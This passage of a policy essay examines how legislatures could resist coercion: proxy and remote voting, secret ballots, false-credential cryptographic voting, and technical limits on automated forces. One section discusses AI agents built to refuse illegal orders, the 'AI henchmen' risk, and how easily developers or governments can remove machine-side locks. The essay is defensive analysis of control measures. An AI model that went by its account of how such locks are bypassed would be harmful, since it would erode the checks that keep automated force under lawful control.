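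Proxy voting reduces the number of people an attacker has to control. Twenty members in the room, each holding ten proxies, could have cast 220 votes including their own, two more than a majority of the House. Members casting proxy votes had to follow written instructions, so an absent member could have exposed a false vote, but only if still free to speak.

When members vote remotely, the main difficulty is knowing whether they are voting freely. Software can check who is voting but not who else is in the room. *A Trustworthy Electronic Voting System for Australian Federal Elections* (2018) calls it difficult or impossible to prove that a remote ballot was cast without coercion. *Phrase-Verified Voting* (2021) describes a low-tech system for small groups, namely university promotion committees, that lets members check that their votes were counted correctly, but it explicitly does not address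 coercion.

East Germany had imprisoned Kurt Müller, a West German Communist member of the Bundestag, when his resignation arrived from East Berlin. Sieberer notes that the Bundestag regarded it as forced and refused to recognise it. That decision was fairly easy because everyone knew where Müller was. It would be much harder to tell whether a member on a video call from home was being coerced by a gunman behind the camera.

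Members could vote from courthouses or regional parliaments, where local officials would check that each member entered the voting room alone. An attacker would then have to block many buildings at once. The checks would not reveal a threat to a member's family, but voting in the chamber wouldn't either.

### Open and secret ballots

An open ballot records each member's position. This prevents a presiding officer from treating silence as consent, as the marshal did at Grodno in 1793, and makes a false count much harder. It also lets voters hold members to account. In 1951 the Bundestag's governing parties wanted to allow a roll call only if a majority agreed to it. Löbe argued that 50 members should be able to demand a roll call, and won by 115 votes to 104.

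A government can also use an open record to identify and punish members who voted against it. Germany elects its chancellor by secret ballot, and from November 1949 to March 1950 the Bundestag allowed secret votes on other matters too, with the choice of a capital in mind. Secrecy protects members from individual reprisals, but it hides their votes from the public and makes it easier for a dishonest presiding officer to invent a result.

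In a small chamber, the vote total may reveal how members voted even if the ballot is secret. Pakistan's Senate approved the 27th Amendment by 64 votes to none while the opposition boycotted it. Even in a secret ballot, that result would have shown that every senator who voted had voted yes. Another option is to record each vote by name but keep the list sealed for a fixed time. That would delay reprisals and preserve accountability if the government could not open the list early.

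### Handing over a false credential

Cryptographers have studied a related problem, the coercion of voters in public elections. *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections* (Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson, 2005) considers an attacker who can order people to vote a certain way, abstain or hand over their secret keys. It calls a system coercion-resistant if the attacker cannot feasibly tell whether a voter obeyed.

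In their scheme, a voter receives a secret credential, a long random code, at registration. The election authorities publish an encrypted copy of every valid credential. A threatened voter makes up a false credential that looks the same and gives it to the attacker. If the attacker votes with it, the system accepts the ballot without warning. The voter later casts another ballot in private with the real credential.

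When voting ends, several authorities jointly shuffle and re-encrypt the ballots, so that nobody can link a ballot to the moment it arrived. They compare the encrypted credentials with the encrypted list and discard the ballots that do not match before decrypting the remaining votes. Mathematical proofs let outsiders check that the authorities counted every genuine ballot and no false ones, without learning which ballots were genuine.

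The protection depends on demanding conditions. *VoteAgain* (2020) points out that voters must be free from coercion when they register and must be able to hide their real keys afterwards. *An Epistemic Approach to Coercion-Resistance for Electronic Voting Protocols* (2009) found that in Civitas, a system based on this scheme, the attacker could also forbid someone to register and would find out if they disobeyed. A corrupt registrar might also keep the real credentials and give voters only false ones. *TRIP* (2022) proposes a registration procedure that would expose this.

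Voters can also make mistakes with false credentials. The 2024 study *E-Vote Your Conscience* tested a prototype with 150 people at a park in Boston. Of those shown false credentials, 96 per cent understood their purpose, but 10 per cent voted with one by accident. A similar error rate would have defeated any of the recent Pakistani amendments that passed with one vote to spare.

A legislature could meet some of the conditions more easily than a country could. It has few members, and it could give them all credentials when they take their seats, usually long before any siege. It could also train them. Timing is harder, because each member needs a private moment before voting closes. A ten-minute vote in a guarded chamber doesn't allow one, so voting would have to stay open for hours or days, which is a serious drawback when members are trying to stop a use of force.

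False credentials also hide disobedience less well in a small legislature. Suppose a president has 108 firm supporters in a chamber of 300 and threatens 43 opponents to reach 151. If all 43 hand over false credentials and then vote no, there are only 108 yes votes, and the president knows that all 43 disobeyed. If 20 give in, the total is 128, and the president knows that 23 lied but not which ones. In a national election, the votes of millions of other people would hide the missing votes.

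*VoteAgain* instead lets people vote repeatedly and counts only the last ballot. A frightened voter can obey at first without having to lie, but must be free to vote again before voting ends. *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots* (2017) notes that Estonia and Norway have let voters replace earlier online votes, but doubts that this reduces coercion. It considers false credentials a partial solution at best. Such credentials are still at the research and prototype stage, and no legislature is known to use them.

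This kind of secrecy would reduce accountability too much for ordinary legislation. It might suit a rare vote on renewing the authority of a force that could threaten the members, especially if the names became public later.

### Limits built into the machines

Technical limits on an automated force would make it harder for a commander to act without a valid vote. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the person they work for. They warn about "AI henchmen", agents that would do whatever their principal wanted, and argue that governments should not use AI agents in powerful roles unless those agents follow the law. Their proposal does not describe existing military systems.

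A narrower limit, such as a barrier that keeps military systems away from the legislature, is easier to build. DJI, a large Chinese maker of civilian drones, used to block its drones from flying over places such as airports and the White House. But the organisation that controls the software can easily remove such a limit. In January 2025, DJI replaced its American barriers with warnings that the pilot can dismiss.

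Some laws already put a time limit on the authority to use force. The American War Powers Resolution of 1973 requires the president to end hostilities after 60 days, or 90 in some cases, unless Congress approves them. In 2011 the Obama administration continued operations in Libya past the deadline, arguing that they did not amount to hostilities.

South Korea has tried to apply the idea to martial law. Six parties proposed a constitutional amendment under which a declaration would lapse if the Assembly rejected it or did not approve it within 48 hours. The Standard's *South Korea parliament drops constitutional amendment vote tied to martial law* reports that the amendment needed 191 votes in a chamber of 286. In May 2026 Yoon's former party boycotted the vote, leaving too few members to pass the amendment. The party then began a filibuster, which led the speaker to drop the bill. The boycott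 could block the amendment because the constitution sets the required majority as a share of all members, including those who are absent.

Expiry could also be built into the machines, which might need a new authorisation code every week and shut down without one, so that a leader could not ignore a lapsed approval. The legislature would have to control the codes, because a defence ministry that issued them could go on doing so after losing the vote. This would be dangerous in a war, when an enemy might disable the whole force by jamming the codes.

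American nuclear weapons already have coded locks, but the executive controls the codes. Engineers could divide control among several bodies by using secret sharing, a method cryptographers have known since 1979. In the simplest version, the key is the point where a straight line crosses an axis, and each holder receives a different point on the line. Any two holders can draw the line and find the key, while one alone learns nothing about it. More complex curves can require three or more holders.

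If k of n holders must agree, an attacker has to coerce k of them to force an approval, but only has to detain n − k + 1 to prevent one. With seven holders, the choice looks like this:

| Holders who must agree | Coerce to force approval | Detain to prevent approval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 |

The two numbers always add up to eight, so extra protection against one attack makes the other easier. A country could require many holders to start a domestic deployment and only a few to stop it. German law has a similar rule for disasters that affect more than one state. The federal government can send the armed forces to support the police, but under Article 35(3) it must withdraw them whenever the Bundesrat demands it. Arresting Bundesrat members would be less useful than arresting ordinary legislators, because state governments appoint them and can send other ministers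 in their place.

If only a few keys are needed to stop a deployment, a foreign enemy could steal them and shut down the country's defences. Given enough time, a determined government that possesses the machines could probably also have its engineers remove any of these locks, so the locks would mainly delay it while the legislature met.
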